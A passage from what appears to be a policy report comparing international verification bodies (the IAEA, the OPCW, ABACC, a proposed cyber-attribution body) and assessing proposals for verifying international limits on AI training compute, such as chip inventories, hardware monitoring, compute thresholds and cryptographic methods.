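The governments with the best intelligence least needed the body, because they could already trace many attacks themselves, persuade their allies and impose sanctions. In April 2017, the G7 group of rich democracies stressed each state's ability to reach its own conclusions about who was behind an attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2017), noted this while arguing for an independent organisation.

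An outside body would also have taken some decisions away from governments. A government that makes its own accusations can choose when to make them and when to say nothing. Efrony argues in *An International Attribution Mechanism* that silence and ambiguity preserve states' freedom to operate in cyberspace but hinder the law and enforcement that would hold them to account.

The major powers carry out attacks too. The press widely attributed Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. Under RAND's rules, Iran could have submitted that case. Microsoft expected governments to be reluctant. Lin (2016), in *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments*, welcomed the idea but doubted that such a body could play a meaningful role, mainly because of that reluctance.

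Government reluctance explains the failure of Microsoft's first plan better than the failure of the Consortium, which was meant to start without governments. The Consortium still needed funding, and Davis and colleagues suggested charities or technology companies but did not settle the question. It also needed security companies to cooperate on investigations, though they normally publish their findings quickly to attract clients.

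Later proposals were less ambitious. The Internet Governance Project's *Just the facts* (2019) proposed a network of researchers who would establish the facts of an attack but leave any public accusation to others, partly to avoid making governments uncomfortable. ICT4Peace's *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* proposed a network of organisations that would review each other's attributions.

### A permanent forum

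After the 2017 breakdown, Henriksen expected governments to turn from global talks to agreements among like-minded countries. But they also took the subject to a UN working group open to every member state, which endorsed the 2015 norms in 2021. The endorsement made the norms politically binding on all UN members, according to CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, though still not legally binding.

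On 11 July 2025, after four more years of talks, another such group adopted a final report by consensus. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes its main result as the UN's first permanent forum on international cyber security, now called the Global Mechanism. Its mandate is to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weak defences (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*). It will hold a full meeting every year and a review conference every five years. It has no mandate to investigate an attack or decide whether a state has broken a norm.

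The Mechanism spent much of its first year on procedure. At the organisational session in March 2026, Iran and Russia wanted to change the agenda, and the meeting ended without agreement on it. Delegates adopted an agenda when the first full session opened in New York on 20 July. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, some then complained that the chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, had chosen the leaders of two thematic groups without a formal election. Governments also objected to admitting several outside organisations. Some delegations said these objections deprived the talks of expertise, while others said they kept the discussions from becoming political. If the objections extend to security companies, the Mechanism will lose people who do much of the work of attributing cyberattacks.

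Russia used the July session to press for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Other delegations described a growing overlap between state operations, criminal gangs and activist hackers, which lets governments deny involvement. Australia and Egypt lead the thematic group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on strengthening countries' defences. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that if members take consensus to mean unanimity, the Global Mechanism could stall as earlier talks did.

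### Whether the norms have failed

The proposed body for attributing cyberattacks is an extreme case of a stillborn regime, because governments never seriously negotiated over it. The UN cyber norms don't fit that category, since every UN member has endorsed them and they were voluntary from the start.

Even without a verifier, the norms give governments shared terms for making accusations. After an attack on a power grid, the victim can cite a rule that the accused government has already accepted, and the argument is mostly about who did it. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, both sides accepted that the radar existed and argued about what the treaty meant. Diplomats may also borrow the approach for other technologies. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looks to the cyber talks for lessons for discussions of military AI.

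States have less shared vocabulary for the questions that divided the experts in 2017. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. An accused government and its accuser may therefore agree that attacking a power grid is wrong without sharing a view of what the victim may do about it.

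Critics answer that accusations have changed little. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) finds little sign that states' malicious cyber activity has changed despite the agreed norms. A joint volume by the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai research institute describes disagreements over public attribution as a growing strain on US-China relations. Supporters of the norms cannot point to a measured reduction in attacks, though continued attacks do not prove that the norms are useless, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

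It is also unclear how much an attribution body would have added. Investigators found that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, and Russia still vetoed the sanctions. Davis and colleagues point to a more hopeful case, the Dutch-led investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia denied the findings, but the published technical evidence persuaded most others. A similar body for cyberattacks could help undecided governments judge an accusation, even if it had no effect on an attacker who did not mind being named.

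Governments could first agree on a clear legal standard for the evidence behind an accusation, which would be a smaller step than creating an attribution body. Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, sees value in such a standard and thinks any new body should supplement the many governments and companies that already attribute attacks. The standard would meet part of Cuba's complaint. But it would also force the governments with the best intelligence to publish more of it or make fewer accusations, so they have much the same reason to resist it as they had to resist the attribution body.

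## What was different where bodies were built

The IAEA, the OPCW and a small agency run jointly by Brazil and Argentina regularly send inspectors into nuclear plants and chemical factories in countries that distrust each other. Each began with some of the obstacles that seem to have stopped other proposed bodies, so they can serve as a comparison for the failures.

### The atomic agency's modest start

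President Eisenhower revived the idea of an atomic agency in December 1953, when he proposed one to the UN. He wanted the nuclear powers to give some of their bomb material to an international bank, which would supply it for peaceful uses. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the plan would spread this material around the world. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, an American official had to tell the US Secretary of State that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the spread, it could answer only that "ways could be found".

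In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the International Atomic Energy Agency with or without Soviet help, and it later began drafting a statute with allies and uranium producers. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955. Fischer, who took part, thinks this would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. Bechhoefer (1959) wrote in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the most significant feature of the negotiations "was that they succeeded".

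A member country's only automatic legal duty was to pay its share of the agency's budget. It had to admit inspectors only if it received help through the agency, or if it and a foreign supplier asked the agency to check a deal between them. Baruch, by contrast, had proposed an authority that would control uranium everywhere. Countries that joined the agency hoped to gain reactors, fuel and training, at a time when many scientists expected nuclear power to make poor countries rich.

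Even so, developing countries feared that inspections would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*. The Indian delegate, Homi Bhabha, complained that a rule on surplus plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that received help. The other governments softened the rule. They had already adopted an Indian formula for the agency's board, which gives lasting seats to the most advanced nuclear countries in each region, including India. In October 1956, 81 governments approved the statute unanimously.

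At that final conference Thailand added a clause that let any country invite inspectors to check its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this was naive because they believed no sensible government would ask for inspectors. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting whole national programmes under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

The agency opened in 1957 and for several years had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", as Fischer puts it in a separate article. The United States preferred to supply reactors under its own inspections, and it let western Europe inspect itself. In 1958 India and the Soviet Union tried to stop the board from setting up an inspection division and lost by 17 votes to 6. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice, and the host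 country could reject individual inspectors.

The Soviet Union changed sides in June 1963, which Fischer attributes mainly to its worry about West Germany's growing nuclear industry. The NPT later required members without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under inspection, and the industrial countries among them wanted limits on what inspectors could see. Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany helped develop a method that tracks material through a plant by checking it at agreed "strategic points", the only places inspectors would go on routine visits. Negotiators finished the new rules in March 1971, after eight months.

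### New powers after Iraq

The limits that made the 1971 rules acceptable also helped Iraq hide a weapons programme. At its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, routine inspectors checked the reactors, fuel stores and a small fuel plant, but had no right to enter the more than 80 other buildings, some of which housed work for the bomb. Inspectors came only twice a year because neither of the two reactors held enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The two together held enough, and Iraq later planned to combine their fuel in a crash programme.

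After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found three secret uranium enrichment programmes in Iraq. By French and other estimates, the whole effort would have cost an industrialised country more than ten billion dollars. The head of the UN's special commission thought Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months, while weapons designers who studied the captured documents in 1992 reportedly thought a first crude weapon was at least three years away.

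The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the board that finding hidden nuclear plants would take intelligence from governments, access to suspect sites at short notice and support from the Security Council. The board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand a special inspection anywhere in a country that had put all its nuclear material under safeguards. Governments began to share satellite images, and inspectors learned to test environmental samples for traces of secret nuclear work.

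In May 1997, after 55 committee meetings, the board approved an additional protocol for countries to sign. It gave inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site and to factories that make parts for enrichment plants. Several European governments had objected that it would endanger commercial secrets and that only the more responsible countries would sign.

Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries limited the agency's role in normal times and expanded it after something had gone badly wrong. That is a reason to create a body early, even with weak powers, because governments can then strengthen it after a shock instead of having to create one. But the 1997 protocol came 40 years after the agency was founded, and it took a war to bring it about.

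### Chemical companies that helped to write the rules

The chemical talks started in 1980 with a more ambitious goal, a complete ban with inspectors. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory on-site inspection in 1987, and the negotiators then turned to the thousands of civilian factories that could make poison gas.

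Vaynman and Volpe explain that many countries already inspected their chemical industries, because the products can poison workers and rivers. Chemical companies therefore knew how to show inspectors around without revealing their processes, and they helped negotiators write the inspection procedures. A study by SIPRI and Pugwash, a network of scientists, worked through this problem for thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence institute, credits the study with settling many technical questions about inspecting industry.

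In September 1989, governments and companies met in Canberra, and the chemical industry publicly backed the early conclusion of a chemical weapons treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that this followed months of private negotiation among American, European, Japanese and Australian companies. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks, singles out 1989 as a year of rapid progress.

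Governments also held trial inspections for the chemical treaty. CBW Events lists documents in which Australia reported on a trial in its chemical industry in 1986 and Canada reported on another in 1990. The records of the Conference on Disarmament include trials by Egypt and France, and Australia held another in 1992. But governments also ran about a dozen trials for the biological protocol, so trials alone do not explain why the chemical treaty succeeded. One difference is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to test chemical inspections on each other. The United States, which had the strongest doubts in the biological talks, submitted no official trial there.

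Managed access settled much of the argument about secrets by letting the host lock papers in a safe or cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. This protected companies and military plants that use chemicals for other purposes.

Some American businesses stayed opposed. In April 1997 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearing opened with a description of the treaty as "dangerously flawed" and a warning that foreign competitors would use it for industrial espionage. The Senate approved the treaty later that month. In 2008 the chemical industry's international council, ICCA, said the treaty had so far balanced verification against companies' legitimate interests. ICCA supported the treaty, but it also represented chemical companies and would have had good reason to complain if inspectors had been leaking those companies' secrets.

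### Two neighbours who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina each developed uranium enrichment in secret, and for decades both refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. Civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985, and the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants. In November 1990 the two countries announced a joint system for tracking nuclear material. A treaty in July 1991 created an agency, ABACC, to run it from Rio de Janeiro.

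Inspectors from Brazil and Argentina check nuclear plants in each other's countries. A further agreement, signed in December 1991, brought in the IAEA. Both countries accepted full inspection before either had joined the NPT.

Brazil and Argentina had a much easier problem than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946. Neither had a bomb, both had enrichment programmes, and each could open a plant to the other in return for a similar visit. Their rivalry had also cooled before they created ABACC. The agency is therefore weak evidence that enemies can build such a body, but good evidence that governments can reject one form of inspection on principle and accept another that reveals much the same information. It also fits Vaynman's argument that political change in a rival country creates an opening for arms control.

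### The cases side by side

In the table below, "Yes" means the obstacle was present, and "Disputed" means the evidence points both ways or the people involved disagreed. The first four cases failed or remain unfinished, and the last three produced working bodies.

| Case | Severe trade-off | Unequal starting positions | Veto points | Low distinguishability | Rival aims | Opposed industry | No recent shock |
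|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes: survey would locate Soviet mines | Yes: only the US had bombs | Yes: Soviet veto at the UN | Yes: power and bombs share most steps | Yes: each wanted its own bomb | No: hardly any industry yet | No: Hiroshima ten months earlier |
| Biological protocol | Disputed: US feared for biodefence, but trials protected secrets | Disputed: all had renounced the weapons, but the US had most biodefence | Yes: consensus rule | Yes: vaccines need the same tanks | Yes: inspections against freer exports | Disputed: US firms protested, European ones cooperated | Disputed: Soviet programme exposed, but years earlier |
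| Test-ban treaty | No: distant sensors do most of the work | Yes: some had tested far more | Yes: 44 required ratifications | Disputed: opponents feared hidden small tests | Yes: some wanted to keep the option to test | No: nothing civilian to inspect | No: India and Pakistan tested in 1998 |
| Cyber attribution body | Yes: proof exposes the accuser's sources | Yes: few states can trace attacks | Disputed: UN consensus, but a private body needed no treaty | Yes: hostile code can look ordinary | Yes: quarrel over striking back | No: Microsoft proposed one | No: Ukraine's power cut in 2015 |
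| IAEA | No: at first covered only supplied or volunteered items | Yes: nuclear powers exempt | Disputed: no one state could stop the start, but UN penalties face a veto | Yes: reactors can make bomb material | Yes: technology against controls | No: suppliers wanted sales | Disputed: Hiroshima was old, hydrogen bombs new |
| OPCW | Disputed: managed access helped, but critics feared spying | Yes: two countries held most stocks | Disputed: consensus in the talks, but any 65 states could start it | Yes: ordinary plants can make poison gas | Yes: freer trade against export controls | Disputed: main associations in favour, some firms against | No: Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s |
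| ABACC | No: inspectors see only nuclear sites | No: similar programmes, no bombs | Yes: either country could refuse | Yes: enrichment serves both uses | No: both wanted to keep their programmes | No: state bodies ran the plants | Yes: no attack or accident prompted it |

In all three successes, permitted work was hard to tell from banned work, so this difficulty cannot by itself explain a failure. Governments have sometimes agreed to the extra inspection it requires. Unequal starting positions did not stop countries from setting up the IAEA or the OPCW either. The IAEA accepted the inequality. The nuclear powers kept their bombs and stayed exempt from inspection, and many other countries still resent this arrangement.

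The last two columns, opposed industry and a recent shock, explain even less. No case has an undisputed "Yes" for opposed industry. The Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima, so a recent shock does not guarantee success. In the autumn of 2001, after the United States had rejected the biological protocol but before that December's conference, anthrax letters killed five people in the country, and the American position did not soften. Shocks seem to help more when a body already exists, as the IAEA did in 1991.

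A severe trade-off between transparency and security is the only obstacle marked with an undisputed "Yes" for any of the failures and for none of the successes. But it cannot explain the failure of the test-ban treaty, where the trade-off was mild. Governments or legislators who wanted to keep the option to test could each block that treaty alone. The Baruch Plan and the biological protocol also combined rival aims with a firm veto. All four failures therefore had either a severe trade-off or that combination, and none of the successes clearly had either.

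This pattern is fragile, because anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case ended, and some rule will always fit seven cases. If the consensus rule in the chemical talks counts as a firm veto, the OPCW becomes an exception. Rival aims did less harm in those talks because governments could bargain over them. Countries that wanted freer access to chemicals got promises about trade and help with peaceful chemistry in return for accepting inspectors. The IAEA rested on a similar exchange. In 1946 neither side could offer anything that would have made up for giving up the bomb.

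The table also omits how much each plan required at the start, which may matter as much as anything it includes. The IAEA began with a membership fee and a few research reactors. But a body did not have to start small, since the OPCW had its full powers, at least on paper, from its first day.

### Whether great powers decide everything

Realist scholars of international relations would say this attention to design is misplaced. They think powerful states create institutions when it suits them, so a verification body appears only where those states already agree, and its rules matter little. Vaynman and Volpe note that many scholars explain the NPT this way. Both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they pressed weaker states to join. Coe and Vaynman themselves described this as collusion in 2015.

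The IAEA's early years support the realists. In 1960, members argued bitterly over inspection rules that covered only small reactors, and 19 countries voted against even taking note of them. Five years later, after the Soviet Union had changed sides, members unanimously endorsed a new system for reactors of every size. The drafting had improved, but the Soviet Union had changed sides first, for reasons that had more to do with West Germany than with the wording. American pressure also mattered. Almost every country that had bought American nuclear technology objected to replacing American inspectors with international ones, but gave way because it needed the fuel.

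Vaynman and Volpe reply that shared interests are not enough if inspection would expose too much. The superpowers also agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but that convention has no inspectors. Nuclear plants are separate from most other military work, so inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but they did not raise wider military concerns.

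A good realist answer to this comparison is that the superpowers may have been more willing to have other countries inspected than to be inspected themselves. The NPT sent inspectors to other countries and exempted the superpowers, while an inspectorate for biological weapons would have had to visit them too.

The chemical treaty avoids this problem because it exempts nobody. Both superpowers had accepted compulsory inspection by 1987, yet the treaty was not ready to sign until January 1993. Much of the work in between went into managed access, the rules for protecting factories and military sites during inspections. The years spent on those rules suggest that agreement between the great powers was not enough. The Cold War also ended during this period, so managed access cannot fully explain why the treaty succeeded.

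The realists are probably right that no global body can work against the determined opposition of a great power. Design cannot win over a government that does not want the body at all. The draft biological weapons protocol banned sampling during visits because the United States insisted on it, and the United States rejected the draft anyway. When governments are willing but worried about particular secrets, design can determine whether they agree. Design can also keep a treaty from taking effect, as the test-ban treaty did by requiring 44 listed countries to ratify it first.

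### Powers that nobody uses

The chemical treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it, according to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years.

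In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Governments probably hesitate to request one because the request is a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

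The OPCW relies mainly on routine visits. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 OPCW inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, covering over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared. Inspectors on these visits check whether declarations are accurate, but they cannot find a plant that a government has not declared.

The IAEA has a similar difficulty with special inspections. When it first tried to use one at an undeclared site, in 1993, North Korea refused, and the crisis that followed nearly ended in war. Fischer calls the procedure "very confrontational", which is partly why the 1997 protocol gave inspectors more access on ordinary visits. Even the rules for ordinary inspections spread slowly. At the end of 1996, 63 NPT members had not yet concluded the inspection agreements the treaty required, though nearly all of those with overdue agreements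 had no significant nuclear activities.

Neither organisation can do much about a great power. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. As of that November, the OPCW had opened no official investigation of the charge, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*

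## Inspecting AI compute

Most plans for verifying limits on AI start with hardware. To train an AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts it. This takes data, algorithms (the methods for adjusting the model) and compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations they perform. Harack, Trager and colleagues consider compute the easiest of these to control because it is physical (*Verification for International AI Governance*). A government can hardly prove that it has kept no copy of a data set, and an algorithm may be too valuable to show to an inspector.

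Few companies can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. The chips also use a lot of electricity. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and 10,000 of these draw about 10 megawatts around the clock.

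Because the number of chips is finite, inspectors can work by elimination. The more of the world's chips they find doing declared work, the fewer could be in a secret project. The IAEA uses the same logic to account for nuclear material.

### Counting chips and declaring runs

Proposals differ in what they would forbid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would have a coalition led by the United States and China stop training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic).

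Daley considers a milder agreement that would not limit the size of training runs. The United States and China would each declare large runs in advance, and only undeclared ones would be illegal. Each country would get warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks this could appeal to both only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that expected such a monopoly would have little reason to give warning, much as the United States in 1946 had little reason to give up its lead in atomic weapons.

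Both plans need an inventory of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, the building that houses it may not be. Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the chips, though it had not looked for smaller sites.

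New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors can start at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that a chip registry needs engineering work but no new science. It gives the same rating to a location check in which a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

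Governments would also have to agree on which chips to count. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, but Harack and colleagues warn that the best of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. If they were counted, an arms control agreement would also cover gamers' computers.

The next part, declaring large training runs, already has a legal basis. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The United States had a reporting rule from October 2023 until January 2025, when a new administration revoked it. Both relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

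### Records from the hardware

To check a declaration, inspectors need evidence of what the chips actually did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips, which can log their work
- taps on the network cables, which can record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use

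Three of the six sources of evidence are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. The human sources need little new technology, but they depend on staff being willing to talk. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the other three, which are technical, until researchers solve a long list of problems.

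Some advanced chips can already produce a signed report of the software they are running. Ansari notes that this feature did not yet work across many chips at once, while a large training run uses thousands. A tamper-resistant operation counter inside the chip would be more useful, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that replacing enough of the old chips would take four more years.

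Harack and colleagues say devices outside the chip could arrive sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes fitting network taps to existing data centres and then re-running declared work to see whether the results match. Each side would use computers it trusts, and the two would compare answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone reveal little about hidden computing but become much more useful when the inspector can also re-run the declared work.

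The trials so far are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with an interest in the field's success, reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (August 2026) that it was building a pilot system on a single rack of servers. The training runs that an agreement would cover can fill hundreds of racks. A startup called Lucid Computing was running another trial, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes both failures and successes.

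Ansari argues that the equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA's seals work this way. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows where to start investigating what happened.

### Inspection and response

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres without any new technology. They could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the inventory and check the monitoring equipment. But nobody can tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, so visits would support the electronic records without replacing them.

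Undeclared sites are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually pick out a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, because it needs a large cooling plant. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

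Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections of suspicious sites. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested one, so anyone designing an AI agreement that relied on these inspections to find hidden data centres would need some reason to expect governments to be more willing to request them.

AI inspections would also have to be faster than nuclear ones. In the North Korean case, the IAEA took about eleven months to get from its first inspections to a formal finding, and a large training run may last only three months. Daley points out that once a developer has trained and copied a forbidden model, detection still provides information but comes too late to be a warning. He therefore wants evidence collected during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or loss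 of market access.

Some proposals would let an outside authority switch chips off remotely. Ansari says this still needs research and expects many governments to reject it because it would give whoever held the switch power over their economies. Cutting the electricity to a declared data centre needs no new technology, but someone has to order it, and a great power could refuse to comply.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, possibly sooner. They think less ambitious deals, such as pooling resources for a shared project, could be verified today. In November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers grouped verification methods into human oversight, mathematical proof and monitoring of infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,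 2026). They wrote that these methods "vary in maturity" and need more testing.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a training run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. Suppose an agreement sets it at 10^26. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training uses only part of that capacity. If it uses 40 per cent, each chip does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day.

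10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, drawing some 32 megawatts. That is well above the smallest size that satellites can usually recognise. But the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for could support about thirty such runs at once, if all of them were as good as an H100 and their owners had grouped them into large clusters.

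The proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list set thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. By the same arithmetic, those thresholds correspond to about 320 to 320,000 chips.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Other estimates are of faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median estimate of 16-fold per year, or 60-fold when its author weights the evidence by judgement.

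The table applies these rates to the 32,000-chip run.

| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | H100s needed for 90 days, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 231 models, slow end of the interval | 1.8 | 10,000 |
| 231 models, central figure | 2.7 | 4,400 |
| 231 models, fast end of the interval | 6.3 | 800 |
| Epoch AI, higher figure | 10 | 320 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 130 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 9 |

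At the central rate, the run needs less than 10 megawatts after about 14 months, or after six months at a factor of ten. The on-chip meters that Ansari describes might be in wide use in five and a half to eight years. If the central rate held until then, the same result would take 140 of these chips or fewer.

The bottom rows may be unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. For very small runs, the improvement over a decade may have been only about twentyfold, compared with a usual estimate of 22,000-fold for large ones. A rate measured on large models may therefore not hold for smaller runs. The same study attributes most of the progress to a couple of big changes in method. If that is right, a threshold could remain useful for several years and then become obsolete within months.

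The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A fixed threshold would soon cover many ordinary commercial models, and companies would press governments to raise it. Ansari reports one recommendation to raise the European threshold tenfold for a similar reason. Anyone worried about a particular dangerous capability would want to lower the threshold instead, because reaching that capability takes less and less compute.

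These pressures matter less if the aim is only to know what the leading developers are doing, because their newest models will probably still need huge, visible data centres. Daley accepts this limit and treats training compute as a useful warning sign for now, partly because a model can also become more capable by doing more computation each time someone uses it. A ban on a dangerous capability would need a threshold that falls over time. If changing the threshold required consensus, any member could block the change, so the treaty would have to include a schedule for lowering it or give a committee the power to revise it.

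### Visible buildings and secret work

A large data centre full of AI chips is as easy to see as a missile silo, but like a vaccine factory, it can be used for permitted or forbidden work. The same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or analyse intelligence. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. The operators were cooperating in those tests, and nobody has systematically tried the software against a user trying to disguise their activity.

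In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this makes AI compute hard to distinguish and highly integrated, like biotechnology. AI inspectors may be able to repeat a past computation and compare the results, an advantage over biotechnology inspectors, who cannot re-run a past fermentation. However, repeating the computation requires the code and data that the developer most wants to protect.

Inspectors could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a list of addresses might help an attacker. Baker points out that states have accepted this kind of risk before. Nearly all of them disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But AI computing sites can also contain a company's most valuable product, which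 missile bases usually do not.

Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips in the same places as advanced military equipment, so that a later inspection of the chips would expose less. Governments could do this before any negotiation starts. It is cheap for a planned data centre but expensive for an existing one.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make a treaty harder to reach, because AI also makes it easier to extract secrets from the evidence.

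If a laboratory regularly reports how many of its chips are busy, these seemingly harmless figures may reveal how often it runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. An analyst could combine them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. The other country can also keep the data and examine it again years later with a better AI system. A cautious government will therefore judge each disclosure by the most damaging thing anyone might ever learn from it, and will disclose less, which again raises doubts and leads to demands for more access.

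Daley shows that this can happen, but not that it usually will. Better analysis also lets a rival learn more from the evidence it can collect without permission. Harack and colleagues note that if outside monitoring has already exposed everything an inspector might see by accident, inspection gives away no additional secrets. Satellites had a similar effect for missile silos in the early 1970s. So AI could make governments more reluctant to hand over records but also reduce how much they need to hand over. Which effect is larger probably depends on the site. Outside observers can learn a lot about the size of a data centre, but much less about the code running in it.

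The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory made agreement easier because it revealed so little. A more powerful scanner that showed the whole missile would have detected violations better, but it would probably have been unacceptable. Daley's warning applies most strongly to monitoring that collects data broadly and relies on analysts to find violations afterwards.

### Releasing only the answer

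His remedy is "filterability", which means separating the answer to whether a country is complying from everything else the monitoring could reveal. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

Cryptography offers a way to do this. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data while the other can be sure that the result is correct without seeing the data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove that an event took place while revealing nothing about a model's inner workings.

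Harack and colleagues explain how this might work for a training run:

1. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces a short code for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but would not match if anyone changed it later.
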